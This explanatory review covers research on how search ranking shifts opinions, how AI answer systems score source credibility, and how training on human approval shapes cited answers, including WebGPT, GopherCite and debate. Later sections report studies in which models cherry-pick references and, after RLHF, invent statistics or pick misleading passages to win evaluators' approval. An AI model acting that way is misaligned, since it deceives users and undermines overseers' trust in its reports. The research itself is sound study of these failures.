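| Bias in the order | Opened pages that were supportive: supporters first | Opened pages that were supportive: opponents first | Average opinion change: supporters first | Average opinion change: opponents first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
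| Moderate | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

The results page was balanced overall, but participants opened only 2.3 results on average and favored those near the top. About 55% opened the first result, compared with about 15% for each result from the sixth position down. Under extreme bias, the two groups therefore read quite different material, and their opinions moved apart by 0.67 points, a medium effect (Cohen's *d* of nearly 0.5). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and its *p*-value of 0.01 would not meet the 0.006 threshold they set for their main tests. The result is still a reason not to cite the experiment as proof that ranking has no effect on opinions.

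To separate the effect of a page's position from the effect of reading it, Draws and colleagues looked at the 77 participants who had read equally from both sides. Their opinions changed no differently when supportive pages ranked first than when opposing pages did. This suggests that position itself had little effect, though a group of 77 would reliably reveal only a fairly large one. Among everyone who opened at least one page, those who read a larger share of supportive pages tended to become more supportive. The correlation was 0.34, so the mix of pages accounts for about 12% of the variation in opinion change.

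People chose which pages to open, so the correlation doesn't prove that reading them changed their minds. Their initial opinions did not predict which side they read, which is evidence against the explanation that they opened pages they already agreed with.

### When a lopsided list predicts opinion change

Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, approached the question with DUO, a measure of how one-sided a ranking is. It runs from 0 for the most mixed order to 1 for the most one-sided. "Indexical bias" is their term for bias in the order of documents, as opposed to bias within any one document.

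To calculate DUO, the researchers first have a language model write example articles for both sides of a question. Software converts these articles into lists of numbers and finds the line along which the two sides differ most. Each search result then gets a score for its position on that line. DUO is based on how spread out the scores are among the first two results, the first three, and so on down the list, with more weight on the early results.

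For example, three pages might favour capitalism, each scored +1, and three might favour socialism, each scored −1. The spread here is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

| Order | First two | First three | First four | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + + + − − − | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| + − + − + − | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

The first order gets a DUO score of 1 and the second gets 0, although both contain the same pages. DUO compares a ranking only with other possible rankings of the same documents. A list with five pages for capitalism and one for socialism could also score 0 if no other order would mix them better, so a low score does not mean both sides get equal space.

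To test whether DUO predicts changes of opinion, the researchers asked American adults to rate their agreement with a statement on a seven-point scale. Participants then saw up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, summarised their view with quoted evidence, and rated their agreement again. Across all participants, DUO did not reliably predict the change in agreement, either with AI-written articles (200 trials) or with real web pages (225 trials).

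The score did predict the change in the 118 trials where someone opened at least one article. Its sign showed which side the order favoured, and a one-unit rise was associated with a shift of 0.37 points towards that side. This is consistent with an exposure effect, since a one-sided list should matter little to someone who opens nothing on it. With real web pages, the estimate was 0.39 for people who opened an article and 0.14 for everyone, which implies roughly zero for those who opened none.

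But people decided whether to open anything, and those who did were probably more interested in the question or more willing to reconsider. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the whole sample also don't establish that people who clicked differed from those who didn't.

The experiment compared the two ends of the scale. On real web pages, Google's rankings averaged 0.63 and those of seven open-source systems averaged between 0.64 and 0.67, so switching between these systems would change the order far less than the experiment did.

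### Evidence against the reading explanation

These experiments suggest that ranking affects opinions mainly by affecting what people read. The link between a result's position and whether people read it is well established, because researchers have randomised the order many times. The link between reading and opinion is weaker, and it seems to be absent in people who have already made up their minds.

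In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (Wang and Liu, 2024), 1,321 people with existing opinions each ran three searches on a debated topic. In the first search, people opened an average of 5.3 pages when the opposing side came first and 3.8 when their own side did, but their average credibility rating for the pages they opened stayed between 2.98 and 3.05 on a four-point scale across all arrangements of results. Overall opinion change did not depend on how many of the three searches were biased, though the timing of the biased searches seemed to matter among people who described themselves as less open to opposing views.

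In Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, the 203 participants all held strong opinions. Some saw four neutral pages at the top and others saw four pages that opposed their view. People clicked more neutral pages when those came first, but the average size of the opinion change was about the same in both groups. (This test ignored direction too.)

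People with strong opinions may also refuse to read the other side. In *Navigating the Thin Line*, Cau and Tintarev (2024) showed 257 such people search results ranked to favour the opposing view. They scored the variety of viewpoints each person clicked on, from 0 when every click went to the same stance to about 1.1 when clicks were spread evenly over three. Variety fell from 0.47 under mild bias to 0.28 under strong bias, as clicks shifted towards opposing pages. But 19% of participants opened nothing, and about two thirds of those had been shown strongly biased results. Cau and Tintarev suspect that some gave up because the results contradicted their views.

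Some evidence also supports the credibility explanation. Schultheiß and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Westerwick for the claim that people see Google rankings as a sign of credibility. People who noticed the bias in Epstein and colleagues' 2017 experiment showed a larger shift, which would also fit this explanation but could have other causes.

The large shifts in the voting experiments don't settle whether a high rank makes people trust a result, because the reading explanation also predicts them. Epstein and Robertson put one candidate's best material on the first of five pages, so someone who opened four or five results near the top could easily see only one side. In Draws and colleagues' experiment, the other side always appeared by the sixth result on the same page. The voters also had to choose between two candidates they had often barely heard of, so a slight preference could change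 a vote while barely changing a rating on a seven-point scale.

A cleaner test would control what people read. Researchers could give some people the same pages in different orders and others a different mix of pages, and make sure everyone read every page they were given. If opinions still followed the order among people who had read the same pages, differences in what people read could not fully explain the effect of ranking.

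Draws and colleagues suggest that if exposure is the main cause, search engines might only need to balance the first page as a whole, not every position on it. Their own click data make this doubtful, because even though their pages were evenly split, people under extreme bias still read mostly the side that came first. Readers opened only two or three results, so both sides would have to appear near the top, as they did in the alternating order that removed the shift in Epstein and colleagues' 2017 experiment.

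## How answer systems rank sources by apparent credibility

A page can be on topic and still be wrong, so some systems score *apparent credibility* as well as relevance when choosing the few pages behind an AI answer. Apparent credibility is how reliable a source looks from visible signs such as its publisher, style and citations, whether or not it is right.

### Ways to score credibility

The simplest method is a list of trusted sites. *DR. BENCH* (2025), a test for AI systems that write research reports, uses such a list for grading. For each of 214 tasks, experts chose reliable pages containing the necessary information, excluding forums and blogs. A report earns credit for citing those pages or others on the same sites. Anyone can inspect and dispute a list, but lists cover little of the web. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) studied 65,000 AI answers that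 cited 83,533 different sites. The quality ratings it used cover 11,520 sites, so at least 86% of the cited sites had no rating.

A system can score an unlisted site using facts about its publisher or writer, such as whether the publisher is a government body, the writer's qualifications, or the writer's number of followers. It can also compare documents and treat a claim as more credible when several of them make it. This works if the documents are independent, but five sites that copied the same press release provide no more evidence than the press release itself.

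A more thorough method is to check claims one at a time: software splits a page into factual statements, searches for evidence on each, and records whether the evidence agrees. This takes many more searches, and the evidence has to be credible too. Finally, a developer can ask a language model how authoritative a source looks, a skill that *AuthorityBench* (2026) sets out to measure. A developer can also train a model on people's judgements of its references, as OpenAI did with WebGPT, an early system.

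### Baidu's trust score

*From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these methods, built by a team mostly from the Chinese search company Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The older ranking they started from scored each page on relevance, authority (based on the type of website), freshness (based on the publication date) and quality (based on how clearly the page presented its content). The researchers argue that these signs help people decide what to open but don't establish that a page is right, and someone reading an AI answer may never open the page.

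The new system first ranks pages by how much information they contribute to the answer. It then puts each page through three tests, scoring 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The source test depends on who published the page. Government and company websites normally pass automatically. An individual passes only if their field fully matches the question's and their profile looks sound, based on signals such as credentials, publishing history and audience size. For the question "Is the iPhone 16 Pro worth buying?", a phone reviewer with more than 100 million followers passes, helped by that popularity, although the older ranking gave individuals a low score. The manufacturer's own website would also pass, with no check on its independence.

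The time test compares the date the information describes with an estimated expiry date for that question. One example is a search in August 2026 for the spokesperson of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain. A page published two weeks earlier said the company had signed the skier Eileen Gu. The system traced this news to 2021, found that it no longer applied, and promoted a page from 2024 that named the actress Liu Yifei.

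In the claim test, the system searches for evidence on each of the page's checkable statements that matters to the answer. The page passes only if the evidence supports all of these statements, so it also fails if there is too little evidence to support or refute one of them.

The trust score is the lowest of the three results. A current government page with one unconfirmed claim gets min(1, 1, 0) = 0 and the system drops it, whereas an average would give it 0.67. Pages that pass keep their original order, so the score filters pages but doesn't rank them. This strictness protects users from pages that are only mostly right, but it could remove the first accurate report of something new, because no other source would confirm it yet.

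The researchers tested each change separately against the method it replaced. An AI grader classified answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and human judges compared old and new answers without knowing which was which. "Net preference" is the share of questions on which judges preferred the new answer minus the share on which they preferred the old one.

| Old method | New method | Rise in acceptable answers | Net preference |
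|---|---|---|---|
| Type of website | Publisher's field and profile | 5.2 points | 2.7% |
| Publication date | Date the content describes | 4.1 points | 3.5% |
| Fixed freshness rules | Expiry date for each question | 3.0 points | 2.4% |
| No claim checking | Claim checking | 3.9 points | 4.2% |

The gains are small but all in the same direction. Cutting irrelevant text from the pages produced a larger gain than any of the trust tests, with a net preference of 8.9%. The researchers give no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The judges chose the answer that better met the user's need, so their preferences don't measure accuracy.

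The paper also describes how the claim test can fail when web pages repeat one another. Many pages claim to report what Zhang Xuefeng, a well-known Chinese education adviser, thinks of Wuyi University, but he made no verifiable statement about it. The test can count these pages as independent confirmation and accept the false quotation.

### Ten pages and three places

A simpler design averages each page's relevance and credibility. Suppose a search finds ten pages, each with a relevance of 0.7. Six support answer A and have a credibility of 0.8, while the other four support answer B and have a credibility of 0.6. With equal weights, each A page scores (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75 and each B page scores (0.7 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.65. If the system shows only the top three pages, all three support A, so the sources appear to agree even though four of the ten support B.

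Giving credibility less weight wouldn't change this. The pages are equally relevant, so any weight above zero ranks all six A pages first. If the system picked three pages at random instead, the user would see both answers 80% of the time, only A 17% of the time, and only B 3% of the time.

This ranking helps users if pages that look more credible are also more likely to be correct. When A is right, the user avoids four wrong pages, at least one of which would have appeared in 83% of random selections. When A is wrong, the user sees none of the pages that could have corrected the answer, and the three sources make the mistake look well supported. If the more credible side is right in 90% of such disputes, a user who accepts the answer will usually be right. In the other 10%, the sources give the user no reason to doubt the answer, so overreliance is very likely.

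Credibility is probably a good guide to the dose of a common medicine, because official bodies check doses carefully. It is a worse guide when official pages are out of date or the A pages copied one another. If all six A pages came from a single press release, the real split would be one independent source against four.

A pass/fail filter could treat the same ten pages differently. If the pass mark for credibility is 0.5, all ten pass and credibility has no effect on their order. If it is 0.7, the filter removes the B pages, even when the system has room to show all ten.

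An answer system that cites three sources could reserve one for the opposing view, but this would overstate the support for a view that only one page in a hundred supports. The system could instead tell the user how many of the pages it retrieved support an answer, such as six out of ten, as long as it leaves out duplicate pages.

### Curated sources and the open web

A stricter way to control credibility is to search only material that experts have already approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open-web search at Evrópuvefur, a publicly funded University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union (EU). Iceland was preparing for a referendum on 29 August 2026 on whether to resume talks about joining the EU.

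The researchers generated 287 questions from the public debate. Google's Gemini models answered each one twice, once using about 670 expert-written articles and once using a live web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

| | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
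| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Factually accurate, all reviews | 71% | 81% |
| Factually accurate, if the answer addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if the answer addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The 6% and 35% figures aren't directly comparable because reviewers could flag the curated articles only for being out of date, and web pages only for being untrustworthy or irrelevant. Untrustworthiness accounted for 87 of the 110 flags on web pages, and reviewers complained most often about partisan outlets and opinion pieces.

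The curated articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so they often had nothing on the current debate. Of the curated answers that failed to address the question, 87% stated that the material was insufficient. These answers counted as failures on the reviewers' form, but they are fairly safe because a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

Combining the figures suggests that, for every 100 questions, web search would produce roughly 60 answers that address the question and have no flagged source, compared with between 42 and 49 from the curated articles. Web search also gives more doubtful answers, and a user can't easily tell them from the good ones because web answers with flagged sources did not differ significantly from the others in how well they read or kept to the topic. Reviewers who had looked at the sources judged 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the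 rest.

Most flags reflect only one reviewer's opinion, because two reviewers independently flagged a source in the same answer only six times. The reviewers could also see which method had produced each answer.

The instructions for web search already included a list of trusted sites to prefer. When the researchers reran the questions with and without the list, listed sites received 21% of citations with it and 12% without it. Even with the list, about four in five citations went to other sites. A developer who wants only trusted sources would have to block all others, which concentrates editorial power in whoever keeps the list. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of a public body having that power. They suggest adding the service's own articles to the sources that web search can use.

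The choice of sources also changed for no obvious reason. Iceland's public broadcaster, RÚV, is the country's most widely used news source, yet none of the 287 original web answers cited it. In the later runs, with the same model and nearly the same instructions, it received 50 citations with the list and 50 without. The original and later runs used different citation formats and took place a few days apart. The findings from an audit of one setup may therefore not apply to another setup of the same model.

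### What language models treat as convincing

The pages a system chooses may contradict each other, and the model's answer will agree with only some of them. Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models yes-or-no questions, each with two paragraphs supporting opposite answers, and recorded which paragraph the model's answer matched. They ran every pair in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. A paragraph's relevance to the question strongly influenced the model's answer, while features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. The researchers also asked the models which paragraphs were persuasive, but the replies correlated little with which paragraphs the models' answers had matched.

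Later experiments varied the name of the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 openly available models on facts about invented people, places and products, so that nothing in a model's training could favour one version. They gave each model two tables that differed in a single detail, such as a person's nationality, and measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they added sources. For example, if a model gives version A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when A is attributed to a newspaper and B to a social media user, the newspaper's advantage is 20 percentage points.

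Government sources had the most influence on the models' answers, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, governments and newspapers each outranked both kinds of individual. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers also had more influence. This order is a sensible rule of thumb, but nothing in the experiment made the government's version true. The best response was that the question couldn't be answered, yet most models usually picked a version even when they were given the option to say so.

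Models could switch to a less credible source's claim when that claim appeared more than once, much as the repeated pages about Wuyi University produced a wrong result in Baidu's claim test. Schuster and colleagues developed a training method that cut this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*) showed 12 models pairs of articles that had the same meaning but were attributed to different real publishers, and asked which article was better. Some preferences were reasonable. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences were harder to defend. One small OpenAI model chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time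 under its full name and 53% under its X handle. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently from its founding year, although the two give the same information. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

These findings are a problem for developers who ask a model to score credibility. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, when models were asked which source was more credible, they chose the opposite of their actual preference in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model could therefore give a page a low credibility score and still base its answer on it. Both teams tested models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small, so the exact preferences may not hold for current products.

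The order of sources can change a model's conclusions as well as its citations, especially on obscure subjects. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and services using extracts from web pages, then shuffled the extracts and asked again. Well-known names moved by 2.3 places on average, and obscure ones, such as family law firms in Toronto, moved by 4.2. When the researchers told the model to use only the extracts, shuffling moved the obscure names by 0.5 places. Instructions did little to remove a preference for particular publishers, but they did make these rankings more stable.

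### Which sources chat assistants cite

Audits of finished products measure the combined result of these choices. For *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked ChatGPT (with two models), Perplexity and Qwen Chat about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They ran the tests in late 2025 and rated the cited sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, a catalogue of media ratings, and their own categories for sites such as government pages.

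| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

Non-credible citations were rare, but an assistant that cites 20 sources has many chances to include one. The harm also depends on how much of the answer relies on such sources. Qwen Chat seldom cited them, but when it did, they supported about 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

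The researchers worded each claim once as a fact-checker might and once as someone who believed it might. With the believer's wording, the share of non-credible citations rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and from 1.9% to 2.2% for GPT-5. The share hardly changed for the other assistants, and all these differences were within the margins of error. The topic mattered more, with GPT-4o's share at 1.3% for health and 4.6% for the war in Ukraine.

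A user's goal can change the mix of sources far more than their beliefs can. In Chen and colleagues' test of 300 questions about consumer electronics, AI systems took 59% to 86% of their citations from independent media when the user was comparing products, but 52% to 68% from company websites when the user wanted to buy something. A shopper who types "buy" instead of "best" may therefore get an answer based mostly on company websites.

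Yang used questions from real users, who compared answers from two AI systems side by side in spring 2025. Between 90% and 96% of the news citations went to outlets rated as high quality, depending on the company behind the model. But news made up only 9% of all citations, so these figures don't cover most of the sources cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, the quality of the news sources had no detectable effect on the choice, though users tended to prefer longer answers. A company that tunes its system to win such comparisons would have little reason to improve its sources.

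Media ratings also can't tell whether a person wrote a particular page. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four assistants and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. (ChatGPT's figure is probably too low, because it matches 765 flagged pages divided by all 10,453 pages cited, including those the detector never read.)

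In the researchers' checks, Pangram mislabelled none of 200 human-written texts but missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be nearer 23%. AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and some of the flagged pages came from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, which many lists of trusted sites would include. But 97% of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most cited sites, and a system is less likely to have ratings for those less cited sites.

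### How publishers exploit the signals

Companies now adapt their pages to appear in AI answers, which is called answer engine optimisation. Some of this is harmless, such as stating prices and dates clearly. But publishers can also imitate each credibility signal. A page can carry a new date over old news, as the page about Luckin Coffee did. A brand can publish a "best of" list and put itself first, a tactic that Allaham and Diakopoulos mention. Khan and colleagues warn about impersonation, because models tend to treat names and web addresses that look alike as the same source.

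Agreement between documents is perhaps the easiest signal to fake now that AI can generate text in bulk. Einarsson and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, of a Kremlin-linked network that publishes millions of articles a year but has very few human readers. Leading chatbots repeated the network's claims in a third of the responses tested. Even a single page can be enough. After a journalist put an invented claim on a personal website, mainstream AI assistants were repeating it as fact within a day.

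These cases don't prove that propaganda dominates the assistants' sources in general. Vykopal and colleagues found about 130 citations of disinformation sites in answers about the war in Ukraine, a small share of all citations on the topic. Roughly three quarters of the 130 were to outlets tied to Russian propaganda. Follow-up research on the Kremlin-linked network attributes the problem more to "data voids", questions on which few authoritative pages exist. The Icelandic researchers faced the same shortage on many of their referendum questions. Stricter filtering would leave a system with little or nothing to cite on such questions until a reliable publisher covered them.

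## WebGPT and training a model to choose its own references

OpenAI's WebGPT learned from people's judgements of its references. The model is long out of date, but *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole procedure, including what the human graders had to check. The researchers also saw a risk that a model trained on graders' approval may learn to show them only the evidence that makes its answer look good.

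### From browsing to the best of 64 answers

The researchers gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page and a short record of its earlier steps. It then issued one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. Each quotation went onto a list of references. When the browsing ended, the model wrote its answer using only the question and that list, without access to anything else it had read.

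Contractors used a version of the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and the model learned to imitate them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Imitation alone is unlikely to produce answers much better than the contractors' own, so the researchers also collected about 21,500 comparisons. For each comparison, a contractor spent about ten minutes reading two answers to the same question and their references, then chose the better answer or called a tie.

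Contractors could also rate on the form how trustworthy the references were and how well they supported each claim, but these ratings were usually optional. Training used only the contractor's final choice between answers, so doubts about a source affected the model only if they changed that choice.

A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores sets the predicted chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

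P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. People preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

Picking from so many attempts can make rare answers common. Suppose one attempt in a hundred quotes a persuasive but misleading page. A user who gets a single attempt would see such an answer 1% of the time. With 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one quotes such a page is 1 − 0.99^64, or 47%. If the reward model scores that answer highest, the user sees it nearly half the time. Rare, excellent answers can become common in the same way, so a lot depends on which answers the reward model has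 learned to score highly.

### Preferred answers and true answers

People preferred WebGPT's answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations and gave new contractors much shorter instructions, because Reddit answers don't usually have references. Nakano and colleagues consider the comparison with the contractors' answers more meaningful, since graders could check the references on both sides.

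Neither figure measures truth, so the researchers also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may answer by repeating common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure is lower because answers such as "I have no comment" count as true but not informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3, which had no browser, but worse than people.

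One TruthfulQA question asks whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish. GPT-3 declined to comment. WebGPT replied that wishes can come true "by the power of thought", citing an unreliable source. The researchers picked this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures were. They suspect that WebGPT handled such questions badly because it had trained on Reddit questions, which are different. The format may also have contributed. GPT-3 declined to comment on 49% of the questions when its instructions encouraged caution, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. WebGPT also needed something to quote, and most pages about the power of wishing are probably by people who believe in it.

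### Why support is easier to judge than truth

Nakano and colleagues let contractors check answers against the quoted passages instead of researching the answers themselves. Checking an arbitrary claim can take expertise and hours of reading, and two careful people may still disagree. Checking whether a quoted passage supports a sentence mostly takes reading the passage. Clear instructions are also easier to write for this task, which makes graders more consistent. Even so, two contractors agreed on the better answer only 73% of the time.

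The shortcut leaves out whatever the model did not quote. Suppose ten trials have tested whether a supplement prevents migraines, and only three found a benefit. One answer recommends the supplement and quotes two of the positive trials, both from respected journals. A grader who marks it as well supported has made no mistake, because the quotations are real and back the claim, but the grader can't tell from that answer that the other seven trials found no benefit. Another answer quotes trials on both sides and concludes that the supplement probably doesn't work. The grader may well prefer the first answer because it is shorter and more satisfying.

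Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure gives models an incentive to "cherry-pick references" that graders will find convincing, even if the references don't reflect the evidence fairly. They expected this to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. Their evidence that WebGPT already did this is weak. They point to its tendency to accept the assumptions in a question, which they tested with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each worded as a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question. The believing versions seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but 60 questions were too few to be sure. The wording had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed the belief.

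The paper also warns about overreliance. WebGPT made fewer false statements than GPT-3, but its citations made it look more authoritative. Suppose a model without citations gets 40 out of 100 questions wrong and people believe half of those wrong answers, leaving them with 20 false beliefs. If a model with citations gets only 25 wrong but people believe 22 of those answers, they end up with two more false beliefs despite using the more accurate model. This could happen even if the model chose its references fairly.

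### GopherCite's well-supported falsehoods

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which made it even easier to check whether a source supported an answer. The system sent the user's question to Google and gave the results to a language model, which wrote an answer followed by a single quotation. Software forced the quotation to match the source word for word. Human raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to support it, and DeepMind trained a reward model on their judgements.

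Raters found 80% of GopherCite's answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, close to the 83.5% for human-written answers. For questions that needed an explanation, 67% of its answers met that standard. GopherCite could decline to answer when its reward model gave a low score. When it attempted only the 70% of questions where its answers scored highest, the results rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for those that needed an explanation. But the score measured how good the answer and its quotation looked, so GopherCite could still give a false answer that its quotation supported.

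On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Some of this gap is harmless, since few readers would take that answer literally. The more serious problem is that probably no one had written a page stating that Red Bull does not give you wings, so the model had nothing to quote for the true answer. It did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because someone had written an article debunking it.

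Menick and colleagues give an example of cherry-picking, a quotation from a study that several other teams failed to replicate. GopherCite's reward model couldn't have detected this, because the researchers limited its input to what the human raters saw, which included the quotation but not the rest of the page or the other studies.

### Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

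Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, and to write short programs. Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training. They had three minutes for each reading question, with access to the passage, and ten minutes for each program.

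| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose although the answers were hardly any more correct. The model became more persuasive partly by using selective or invented evidence. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. In other cases it picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and even evaluators who checked found this hard to spot. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often.

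These results have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code for the reading task cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passages. The model being trained could therefore only learn to make its answers sound right. Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, but their paper doesn't mention this.

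Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had produced no gain. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming models, although about a third of the programming prompts were also missing text. They accept that training on approval can reward models for misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. But they think the effects in the table are probably overstated, and that seems right.

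The dispute still bears on references, because training went well when the reward model had the text that settled the question and badly when it had only the argument. WebGPT's graders were somewhere in between, since they saw real quotations, which Wen's reward model lacked, but didn't see the pages WebGPT had left out.

### Letting a second model present the other side

The WebGPT and GopherCite papers both suggest *debate* as a remedy. In this method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. In the migraine example, the second model would have a strong incentive to quote the seven trials that the first left out.

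Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, while a judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge. It also cites a 2023 experiment with human advisers in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

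In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with cited sources. Sixty-eight people, half with mainstream views about Covid-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true. They judged 448 claims after a debate and 448 after talking to a single AI adviser, which the researchers had told to argue for the wrong side about half the time. Both conditions used GPT-4o and gave it relevant references to cite.

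Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. Debate's advantage was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the sceptics' result could be due to chance. Combining the published subgroups shows that much depended on the adviser.

| Condition | Judgements | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
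| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People were much less accurate when the adviser was wrong, but real answer systems aren't wrong half the time. If the adviser is right with probability *p*, and people respond as they did here, their accuracy is 0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*). This equals the 70% accuracy people reached with debate when *p* is about 0.70, so with a more reliable adviser they would do at least as well without the debate.

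Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection in *Confirmation Bias*. They knew of no public experiment in which people helped by such a method had judged better than a leading model answering on its own. Their own attempts didn't achieve this either. In the first, 192 people answered difficult questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw a short argument for each possible answer. Those who saw both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, while the model alone got 75%.

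In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions on law, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). They saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of suggested questions to investigate. Their final answers were correct 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so people did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

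The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less so than in its right ones. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". This weakens the idea that users can make up for selective references by checking the answer themselves. A non-expert may not know what contrary evidence would look like, and experts judged only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions likely to lead people towards it. The short arguments in the first experiment were also a weak form of debate, because neither side could reply to the other.

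### Newer debates and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and debates with three turns per side. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who judged alone after a debate about the claim itself. With a single adviser, again wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

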